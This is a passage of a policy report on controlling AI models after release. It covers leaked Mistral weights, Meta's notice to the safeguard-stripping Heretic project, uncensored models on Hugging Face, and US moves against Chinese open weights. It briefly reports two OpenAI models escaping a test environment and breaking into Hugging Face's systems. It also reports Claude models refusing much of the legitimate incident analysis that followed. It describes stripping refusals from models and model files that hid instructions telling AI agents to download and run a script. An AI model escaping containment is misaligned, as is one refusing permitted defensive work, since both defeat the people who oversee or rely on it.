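Several licensees can make themselves harder to identify by averaging their weights, which blends their codes. With 10,000 licensees and the 64 adjustments described above, the owner could always identify the members of a group of five, but not always those of a group of eight, the next size tested. Longer codes let the owner identify larger groups. Marking also lowered accuracy slightly, to 96.9% of the original on average.

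A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying or running the files. It identifies the customer whose copy leaked, but that customer still has to work out which employee took the files, or whether an intruder did. It can identify the customer only if each recipient gets a different copy. If a developer publishes the same file for everyone, a watermark can show where the file came from but not who passed it on.

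Mensch did not say how miqu's watermark worked or whether it helped Mistral trace the leak. Mistral traced it to one customer within days, which it could have done if each customer's copy had a different watermark. But only a few customers had the model, so Mistral could also have asked them, or the employee may have confessed. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's page, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the files to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a quantised version, which fits Mensch's wording better.

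A watermark can only deter people who expect the owner to act on it. Mistral did not name the customer or the employee, and no lawsuit or other penalty became public. The same was true after the LLaMA leak, even though the torrent contained a traceable link.

Tracing a leak matters less when outsiders steal the files and announce the theft. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes a 2026 case in which a group called TeamPCP took roughly 5 GB of Mistral's source code and offered it for sale for about $25,000.

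### Mensch's pull request

Mensch opened a pull request on miqudev's page titled "Might consider attribution". One user called it "the funniest pull request of all time". VentureBeat described it as a comment, but miqudev's file history shows that Mensch proposed an edit to the model's description and that miqudev accepted it. A later version of the description has the words "Leaked from" above a large logo drawn in block characters, which is probably what Mensch added.

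There is no public record of a takedown request from Mistral. The day after Mensch's confirmation, The Decoder reported that the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model. A user asked for its removal in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage companies from sharing their work on Hugging Face. Others replied that they would upload it again or put it on a torrent. One urged Hugging Face's staff to contact Mistral before taking anything down, saying that Mistral didn't seem to care.

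The miqudev page and all three files were still online in April 2025. A mirror of the page from May 2026 gives instructions for downloading the files, so the original was probably online then too.

### Conversions, merges and improvised licences

The leaked files were convenient for running the model but awkward for changing it, because common fine-tuning tools work with 16-bit weights. Within days, a user called 152334H had converted the five-bit file to 16 bits, though this recovered none of the lost precision. A user on the discussion page compared the conversion to scanning a blurry photograph, which lets people edit it in Photoshop but makes it no sharper. The converted model took up about 138 GB, nearly three times as much as the five-bit file.

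By April 2025 Hugging Face listed 25 fine-tuned models and 50 merges based on this conversion. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, or rearranges those of one. The Hugging Face user wolfram built a larger model, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, from miqu alone by stacking three overlapping blocks of its 80 layers (1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80), for a total of 120 layers.

It was unclear what licence these models should have. 152334H first labelled the conversion on Hugging Face with the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, and later replaced it with a home-made "NOMERGE" licence, which forbade people to combine the weights with those of other models without permission. The 50 merges suggest that few people took this seriously, and it isn't clear what right 152334H had to license a model that Mistral had trained.

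According to Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full exl2 3.5bpw* page, the maker of Senku, a fine-tuned version, gave away only the changes. Another uploader wrote in a licence file on Hugging Face that the terms were the same as the original's, although the original had no terms. wolfram asserted that machine-produced weights cannot be copyrighted, a question no court had settled, but advised people to use Mistral's newer official models instead.

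The maker of Midnight Miqu, a merge for role-play and storytelling, was more cautious. The maker's *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5* page on Hugging Face restricts all models derived from miqu to personal use and warns downloaders that they take on the legal risk, although "Mistral has been cool about it so far". Mistral had neither objected nor given permission, and it could still object later.

In August 2026 Puter, a platform for software developers, went beyond personal use by offering Midnight Miqu through its API, and it openly described the model as built from leaked Mistral weights. Mistral's tolerance may have weakened the legal deterrent that seems to have kept businesses away from LLaMA, though one small platform is weak evidence. Several derivatives were still on Hugging Face that summer, including NeverSleep's *MiquMaid-v1-70B*. Interest in at least one had nearly disappeared, with wolfram's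 103-billion-parameter version downloaded 28 times in a month.

### Why Mistral could tolerate the leak

Mistral had less to lose from the leak than a reader might infer from the benchmark scores. The model was old, and Mensch ended his announcement by telling people to "stay tuned" for better ones. Mistral Large followed on 26 February, less than four weeks later. The leaked model was a free rival to Mistral Medium and did better on some tests. But a company building a product on miqu would have had to run a 70-billion-parameter model itself, with no licence or support, while Mistral's API gave it a newer model without those problems.

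A takedown campaign would probably have failed. Users had already promised to upload the files again, and a formal notice would have relied on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Mistral's claim was also more awkward than Meta's had been, because Mistral had built miqu from Meta's weights. One user on miqudev's page asked whether the Llama licence applied to miqu, and a legal dispute might have forced Mistral to answer that question.

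It would also have annoyed people whose goodwill Mistral needed. The users who downloaded miqu were largely the same people who tested, adapted and recommended the models Mistral officially released. In the discussion of Mensch's pull request, several of them thanked the company and asked it to release the full version. One user was furious with the others and argued that developers stop sharing because people treat stolen models as a right.

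Mistral continued to publish weights after the leak. In July 2024 it released those of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, under a licence that Willison described as less open than Meta's because it covered only research and non-commercial use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company was still publishing weights in October 2026. There is little reason to credit the leak for this, since Mistral had also published weights before it.

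All of these reasons concern Mistral's own interests. A developer can forgive a leak that costs it some sales, but if a leaked model helps someone break into computer systems, other people suffer the damage. Mistral later took some account of this risk. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned to hold back Large 4's weights for about three weeks while developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities tested the model. A leak in those weeks would have cost Mistral few sales, because the company was about to publish the weights anyway, but it would have spread the model before the testers finished.

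## Removing and outlawing models already in circulation

Meta and Mistral were each dealing with one leaked model. Most of the models that people have tried to remove since then began as lawful downloads. Someone alters an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests or produces a particular kind of image, then uploads it under a new name. Anyone who has the original can do the same, so an enforcer has to deal with future copies as well as existing ones.

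### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

Heretic is a free program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that strips the safeguards from open-weight models. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, May 2026). In May 2026, a firm acting for Meta emailed the project a legal notice about its models derived from Llama.

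The Heretic project complied with Meta's legal notice. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* summarises the statement on Reddit, in which the project's "Chief Heretic" announced that the project was "recanting" its Llama derivatives and had removed them from every weight repository it controlled. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the statement also insulted Meta and its model. It described Llama as one of the 200 best language models available, behind only 168 others from 23 competitors on the LM Arena leaderboard, and noted that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it had made Llama.

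Nobody has published Meta's legal claims in full. AI Productivity guesses in *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* that they rested on the Llama licence, which is plausible. Claims based on the licence would be stronger than the copyright claims Meta made over the leaked weights in 2023.

Under the Llama 3 licence, which *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) compares with its successor, Meta owns the original weights and users have hardly any right to its trademarks. Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the files. On paper, this lets Meta recall a model from one licensee at a time. Meta's use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids people to remove safety measures, so altering that version with Heretic appears to breach it clearly. But the Llama 3 licence also makes users the owners of their own modifications,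 which would complicate any claim to the whole of an altered model.

Meta may also have trouble showing who agreed to its licence. One of the project's models was an altered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. According to Featherless' *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct heretic* (2026), the model's makers started from a copy that another company, Unsloth, had uploaded, so they may never have filled in Meta's form. The licence is still meant to bind anyone who uses the files.

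Featherless, which runs open models for customers, still listed that model in late June, weeks after the project's withdrawal. The listing may have stayed up after the files were gone, so it doesn't prove that customers could still use the model. Hugging Face also hosted altered Llama models from people outside the project. One of these, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic*, was still available in late May.

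The notice apparently concerned the altered weights and not Heretic, the program that makes them. GitHub, where Weidmann publishes the program, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value. So people who missed a withdrawn model could use Heretic to make another from Meta's own files.

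The project also became harder to pressure. It started hosting its code on a second platform, Codeberg, which is based in Germany, and planned to add more hosts. It was also working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any single provider. Altered Llama models were slightly harder to find in June than in April, but other companies' models were no harder to find.

### How many altered models Hugging Face carries

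Hugging Face is in a stronger position than Meta because it can remove any model from its own site, whoever made it. Many models there are candidates for removal. The security firm ThreatDown counted those whose uploaders labelled them with words such as "uncensored", and the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) gave a similar figure for July in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

| Source | What it covers | Figure |
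|---|---|---|
| ThreatDown | Models on Hugging Face that their uploaders labelled as free of safeguards | More than 6,000 |
| ThreatDown | Downloads of those models in 30 days | 22 million |
| ThreatDown | New ones per month | 75 in July 2025, 822 at the peak in April 2026 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models on Hugging Face with such labels in July 2026 | More than 6,500 |
| The Irish Times, quoting Weidmann | Models made with Heretic by May 2026 | More than 3,500, with 13 million downloads |

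The figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They also depend on labels, so they miss altered models whose uploaders described them more discreetly. Download counts are a poor guide to how many people download the models, since one person may download several versions and an automated system may download the same one every day. Still, an average of more than 3,000 downloads per model per month is far too many to come from only a handful of specialists.

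Monthly uploads rose elevenfold in nine months, even though the platform already had rules against malicious models. At April's rate, a moderator would have had to review 27 new models a day to check them all.

### One removal and many exceptions

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its uploader had marketed as altered "for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had several other models on the site in November, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which users could access after accepting some conditions. Other accounts advertised models for cyberattacks just as openly, and the makers of one boasted that it had produced working ransomware in their tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the rest.

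Hugging Face's policy leaves room for models without safeguards. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the platform restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", along with content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without safeguards will help with an attack if somebody asks, but it will also answer a novelist or a security tester. Whether it was designed for attacks depends on its maker's purpose, and often the only evidence of that is the name and description the maker chose. A maker can easily satisfy such a rule by choosing a more neutral name. The rule also doesn't fully explain Hugging Face's decisions, since models with incriminating names stayed up.

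Weidmann defends altered models by arguing that removing the safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work made the alterations possible, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". The case against altered models has strengthened as open models have improved. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that without its restrictions it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepted that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but considered it different to offer the finished product to everybody.

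Much of Hugging Face's enforcement depends on other people's complaints. Its *Moderation* guide explains that a user who reports a repository has to give a reason, and that the report opens a public discussion. The discussion makes the platform accountable, but it also lets anyone who wants a copy see that the model may be removed and download it first.

Hugging Face acts more consistently when nobody disputes the harm. In November 2026 the security firm Malspark found five repositories with malicious model files. Two contained a Windows trojan, which attacks the computer of whoever opens the file, and three contained hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had been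 downloaded 173 times. KIberblick matched the two files by their SHA-256 value, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It also warned that anyone who had already downloaded one of the five still had it.

Judging by their names, at least four of the five offered models with their safeguards removed. People who look for such models have to trust the strangers who upload them, and that risk may deter some casual users who are not deterred by the platform's rules.

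### Nvidia's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, so it may soon control the platform's rules. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the platform had more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Only about one in 460 of those models is therefore openly labelled as lacking safeguards. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models "from every model builder" and to rival chips.

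That promise concerns competition and has little to do with moderation. Nvidia could keep it and still ban every model whose safeguards someone has removed. The sale also hasn't closed yet. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether companies keep such promises, it should close in the first half of 2027. The page also reports that Huang resigned as chief executive in November, so other people will have to carry out the commitments.

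Nvidia sells chips to people who run models on their own machines, which gives it a reason to keep the catalogue large. But it is a far bigger company than Hugging Face and has more to lose from a lawsuit or an angry government. Adam Thierer predicted that lawmakers would regulate open models by pressuring platforms, and that seems more likely to come true with Nvidia as the owner.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

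Image models raise a different problem because some of the images they produce are illegal to make or possess. The best-known case is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator that the New York company Runway published on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, asked Hugging Face to remove the model, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property, and then withdrew the request.

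In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel looked for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, parts of which were used to train Stable Diffusion. The links led to 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

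Thiel did not claim that these images explained everything the model could do. A generator trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, although the abuse images probably made the problem worse. The report advised people to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures, where feasible.

The advice was hard to carry out. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline at once and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change models already trained on the original list. By the end of 2023, people had been building on the model for over a year, and thousands of derivatives were in circulation. A filtered successor had come out in late 2022, but many users disliked its results and kept using the older model.

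Runway deleted its Hugging Face repository in late August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report. It gave no public explanation, so it isn't clear whether the report influenced the decision. Programs that automatically fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working. Volunteers unconnected with Runway soon put up a mirror, labeled as a copy of the deprecated original. Hugging Face left the mirror up, and its own software guides now use the mirror's address in their examples.

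For an ordinary user, the withdrawal meant changing one line of code. It might have achieved more if the host had also refused mirrors, but even then the model's main file was only about 4 GB and was on a great many private machines. But after August 2024, the most popular copy was no longer the responsibility of a company like Runway, which had investors and a reputation.

### Models that Civitai banned

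The clearest evidence of banned models reappearing comes from Civitai, a site where people share image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models that imitate real people. Many of these are small, easily stored add-on files that fine-tune a larger image generator to produce one person's likeness. Some users began archiving the files on Hugging Face before they disappeared from Civitai.

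The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that thousands of the models were on Hugging Face, many of them clearly meant for sexual images. A public search tool let anyone find a particular model in the archive. More than a week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them still up, including one that had been there for almost five months and was for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager.

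These uploads broke Hugging Face's rules much more clearly than the cyberattack models did. The policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent central to the company's approach, including consent to how others represent a person's identity. Transformer sent the company links to every model it had reviewed. Hugging Face removed only some of them and did not ban the few accounts responsible for most of the uploads. Another brief search turned up many more models from the same accounts.

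Before the removals, Hugging Face's head of communications had asked journalists and users to report anything that broke the guidelines. Relying on reports makes sense for a model with an innocent name, but less so when a few accounts have uploaded a whole banned collection and a public tool lists its contents, because the platform could work through the same list. The fact that these models were still on the site in July 2025 is therefore better evidence of how hard Hugging Face tried than of what any platform could do.

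Civitai's ban had some effect. It removed the models from a busy site that offered sample pictures and instructions, and users had to learn where the archive was. But the archive restored the files and the search tool made them easy to find again, which undid much of the ban's effect within a couple of months.

### A British offence of possession

All of these removals depend on a platform or developer willing to act. The British government also targeted users. In February 2025 it announced that it would criminalise possessing, creating or distributing AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and it introduced the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill later that month. The bill as introduced set a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

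British law already covered the images themselves, including computer-generated ones. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included using AI software to make abuse images from photographs of real children. An offence that covers the tool lets police act before they find an image, or when the suspect has deleted the images and kept the model. It also covers people who build such models for others and avoid keeping any images.

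The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do. Having a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for abuse images would be a crime, but having the ordinary version would not, because it is a general-purpose tool. Thiel nevertheless thought that people should stop passing the ordinary version on. Hugging Face has trouble making the same distinction with its cyberattack models, but a prosecutor usually has more evidence than a moderator. Police who have seized a computer may also find the fine-tuning images, the owner's prompts and messages to other users.

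A strict ban on possession makes it harder to prevent abuse, because testers can only find out whether a model can produce illegal images by trying to make them, and succeeding is a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed changes to the bill that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests. Without such an exemption, a law against harmful models would discourage developers from testing their own.

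Few other models would be as easy to outlaw in this way. Child abuse images have no lawful use, so a tool built to make them has none, and hardly anyone argues for a right to own one. A language model without safeguards has many lawful uses, so a ban on owning one would apply to a large number of people who have done nothing else wrong. Judging by the 22 million downloads in a month, enforcing it might take a very large number of searches and prosecutions.

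### Casual users, companies and private copies

Takedowns probably deter some casual users, as Bengio and colleagues argue, but nobody seems to have measured how many, and in most of these cases a close substitute was easy to find. The effect should be larger when a platform removes a whole category at once and keeps removing new uploads. Hugging Face has not done this with either its cyberattack models or the Civitai archive, and most of the evidence so far comes from less thorough removals.

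Legal pressure works better on people and companies that can be identified and located. The Heretic project withdrew its models without a lawsuit. TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025) reports that the maker of GEITje, a Dutch language model, did the same after complaints about its training data. Companies that run models for paying customers are even more exposed, because they earn money from the models and can switch them off. Meta could write to hosts like Featherless if it wanted to do more about altered Llamas, and some American politicians want to make hosts liable for carrying Chinese models. Pressure on these companies would matter most for the largest and most capable models, which few people can run at home.

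It would matter much less for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which runs on a laptop. A possession offence covers a copy on a private disk, but police can enforce it only if they have some other reason to examine the disk.

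## American proposals to bar Chinese open-weight models, 2025 and 2026

American politicians have considered restricting the Chinese open-weight models that many American companies use every day, but by December 2026 the United States had not tried a ban. The British offence covers a much smaller group of tools, which hardly anyone defends. Anyone can download the Chinese models, and a great many people already have, so a ban would be the biggest test yet of whether a government can restrict a model after its release.

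### Hawley's import ban

On 29 January 2025, just after a low-cost model from DeepSeek had caused a sharp fall in American technology shares, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate the American AI industry from China's. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have prohibited the import of AI technology "developed or produced in the People's Republic of China", starting 180 days after enactment. Its definition of technology includes software, which almost certainly covers model weights. The text does not define importation or mention downloads. But weights normally cross borders over the internet, so an import ban that excluded downloads would have had almost no effect.

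The bill applied the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to wilful violations, with a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A separate part banned AI research for or with Chinese institutions, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations.

The ban would have missed most private copies, although in theory a student could have gone to prison for downloading DeepSeek's model. It covered importing a model but not owning or using one, so people could have kept whatever they downloaded during the six months before it took effect. After that, someone who copied the weights from a server in the United States could have argued that they had imported nothing. A prosecutor would have had to show when a copy entered the country and who brought it in, and investigators can seldom determine either from the file.

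The bill was also poorly suited to its stated purpose. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, described DeepSeek as "data-harvesting". That is a reasonable worry about DeepSeek's app, which sends everything users type to the company, but Americans who run a copy of the weights on their own computers send DeepSeek no data.

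Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. LegiList records no action on the bill since. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued that the bill would do more to stifle American innovation than to protect it.

### Four plans inside the administration

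Trump administration officials spent part of 2025 working on measures that would not need a new law. Axios described four of them in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* on 20 July 2026.

| Plan | Whom it would bind | Effect on a copy on a private machine |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department puts Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist | Anyone who supplies the labs with American technology | None |
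| The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber director's office publish a warning about Chinese labs | Nobody, though it would discourage companies | None |
| An executive order lets US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for a breach | Companies that host the models | None on a hobbyist's; a company running a model on its own servers might count as a host |
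| The Commerce Department uses its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models | Probably companies that build products with the models | Unknown, since the draft circulated only inside the administration |

Adding a Chinese lab to the Entity List probably wouldn't cut off American access to its open weights, because people can download them for free without trading with the lab. Axios writes that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and also trades as Z.ai, is already on the list. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* reports that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in production. Nvidia has also published its own quantised version of that model. A listing can still make it harder for a lab to buy American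 technology for its next model, and it may deter cautious companies.

The liability order would probably have had the most effect. Nobody can guarantee that a language model is secure, so a careful cloud company might have stopped offering Chinese models, and its customers would have lost the easiest way to use them. Companies that run models on their own machines would have been harder to regulate. Tom's Hardware points out that a business can run the weights in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators can't see which model is in use. It can also fine-tune a Chinese model with its own data until it is unclear where the foreign model ends.

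None of the four plans took effect in 2025 because, according to Axios, officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation blocked them all. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, and David Sacks, who advises the White House from outside, were important voices on that side. National security officials were on the other side. One of Axios' sources said leading AI labs or their allies also came to the administration every three to five months with a new idea for banning open models.

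By June 2026, a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

### Kimi K3 and the second attempt

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at a conference in Shanghai. At four bits per weight it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, over 40 times as much as the largest LLaMA, and few people own a machine that could run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that the model's release started a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese models.

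K3 mattered because it was, in Axios' words, "just about as good as the domestic technology". Chinese models were already much cheaper. Tom's Hardware gives DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro as $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI bill nearly in half while its use of AI grew. A cheap Chinese model that came close to the best American ones worried security officials more, but it was also worth more to the American companies that would lose it under a ban.

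The administration had changed too. Krishnan had left, and Axios found that supporters of restrictions had grown louder. They also had a new complaint about how Moonshot had made the model. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that an official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and of distilling American models, which means training another model on their output. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

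Axios' sources did not expect a formal ban. One described a "slower and more durable" approach that relied on procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes his advice to create just enough legal risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". But he thought it unwise to frighten the largest cloud companies, because startups would then move to "sketchier providers".

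The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, did publish a security advisory that September, but its purpose differed from that of the warning officials had discussed in 2025. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and two other developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models. They alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies advised American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, and share what they learn with each other. They did not ask American companies to stop using K3. The recommended measures apply to American developers' own APIs, which the developers control, so they might slow future Chinese models but do not affect those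 already published.

The administration had threatened sanctions but not imposed them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. In April, Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) had described a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that would require the government to identify such companies and consider sanctions on them. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was also advancing a milder measure, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

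### The case against a ban

On 24 July 2026, four days after the Axios story, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They accepted their opponents' main premise, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

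Many of the signatories, including Nvidia, Hugging Face, DoorDash and Coinbase, make money from open models. OpenAI signed too, which fits poorly with Sacks's accusation on X that week that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Anthropic, the other company usually counted among those labs, did not sign. The letter is less of a defence of K3 than its timing suggests, because it never mentions China and a government could promote American open weights, as the signatories asked, while restricting Chinese ones.

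Smaller companies depend more directly on the Chinese models. Two days earlier, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies had published their own letter, which JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes in an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The signatories cited a survey of Y Combinator's founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. They called a ban a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not pay.

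Schnapper-Casteras argues that the government should "focus on conduct, not code". The essay asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. A rule against what people do avoids these questions. Prosecutors can pursue the fraudulent accounts behind a distillation campaign and the theft of trade secrets, and the government can restrict chip sales or decline to buy Chinese models for itself. (Schnapper-Casteras is also a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI.)

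Prosecution works well against Americans who misuse a model, but less well against Moonshot's engineers, who are beyond the practical reach of American prosecutors. It also doesn't address flaws in the model itself. For example, if a Chinese model writes insecure code for a hospital, nobody there has done anything a prosecutor would want to punish.

An incident in July gave some support to the companies' argument about defence. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first asked Anthropic's Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like carrying one out. Hugging Face then made progress with Nvidia's version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. An American open model,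 or closed models with better-judged safeguards, might have worked as well, so the incident is a stronger argument for open weights in general than for Chinese ones.

Brookings also compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home while Chinese makers won markets elsewhere. The comparison is fair about the economic harm, but tariffs are much easier to enforce than a ban because a car has to pass through a port.

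### The House chairs' report

The fullest case for restriction came on 20 November 2026 from two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced their findings, says that the investigation began in April with letters to American companies and also examined whether the United States had an adequate open-weight strategy of its own. The chairmen studied three companies:

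- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' machines, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified it.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into more than trivial use, by which it meant at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs.

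These details come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer. The lack of payments and contracts is one reason the government has trouble detecting such use, and one reason sanctions on the developers would do little to disrupt it. The chairmen found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading open-model platform, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

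Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it kept data separate and protected. Both accounts can be true, since a model can serve many customers while doing a small share of a company's total AI work.

### How long removal would take

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment in the foreword to their report. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to Smalley's summary in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the committees warn that removing Chinese models once they are widely used will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

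That estimate rests on the comparison with Huawei, but the companies' answers to the chairmen suggest that replacing models would take less time. DoorDash said that it could replace a model embedded in a larger system in up to six months and move most other uses almost immediately. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take "months of work". Unlike replacing Huawei equipment, it requires no work on cell towers, and a company that rents its models through a cloud service may only need to choose another one and test its product again.

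Chinese models would be harder to find than Huawei equipment. A carrier can look up which masts hold Huawei equipment, but a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. A Cursor customer, for example, could have been using Moonshot's work without knowing it. Replacing the models would take less work than replacing Huawei equipment, but a national removal programme could still take years if the government insisted on finding every derivative.

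### What a restriction would protect against

The chairmen give several security reasons for acting, and a restriction on American companies would help with some far more than others.

An American ban would do little to stop attackers. The report cites tests of Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Testers spent about $4,400 to cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%. The chairmen also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These findings are serious, and Brookings' complaint in August that the security warnings came with little or no evidence now looks out of date. But a ban in the United States wouldn't have kept the model from someone attacking banks in South Korea, and criminals are unlikely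 to obey an import rule.

A restriction makes more sense when the danger comes from the model itself. The report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, and the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour. If a power company uses such a model, the damage happens inside a business the government can identify and inspect, and it matters much less that a hobbyist has the same file. The chairmen's proposal to keep Chinese models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure fits this danger well.

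They also fear that American companies will come to depend on China. Newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Beijing can't recall published models either, so an American company could keep running the version it has. But it would lose later versions and might be left with an ageing model and no good American replacement.

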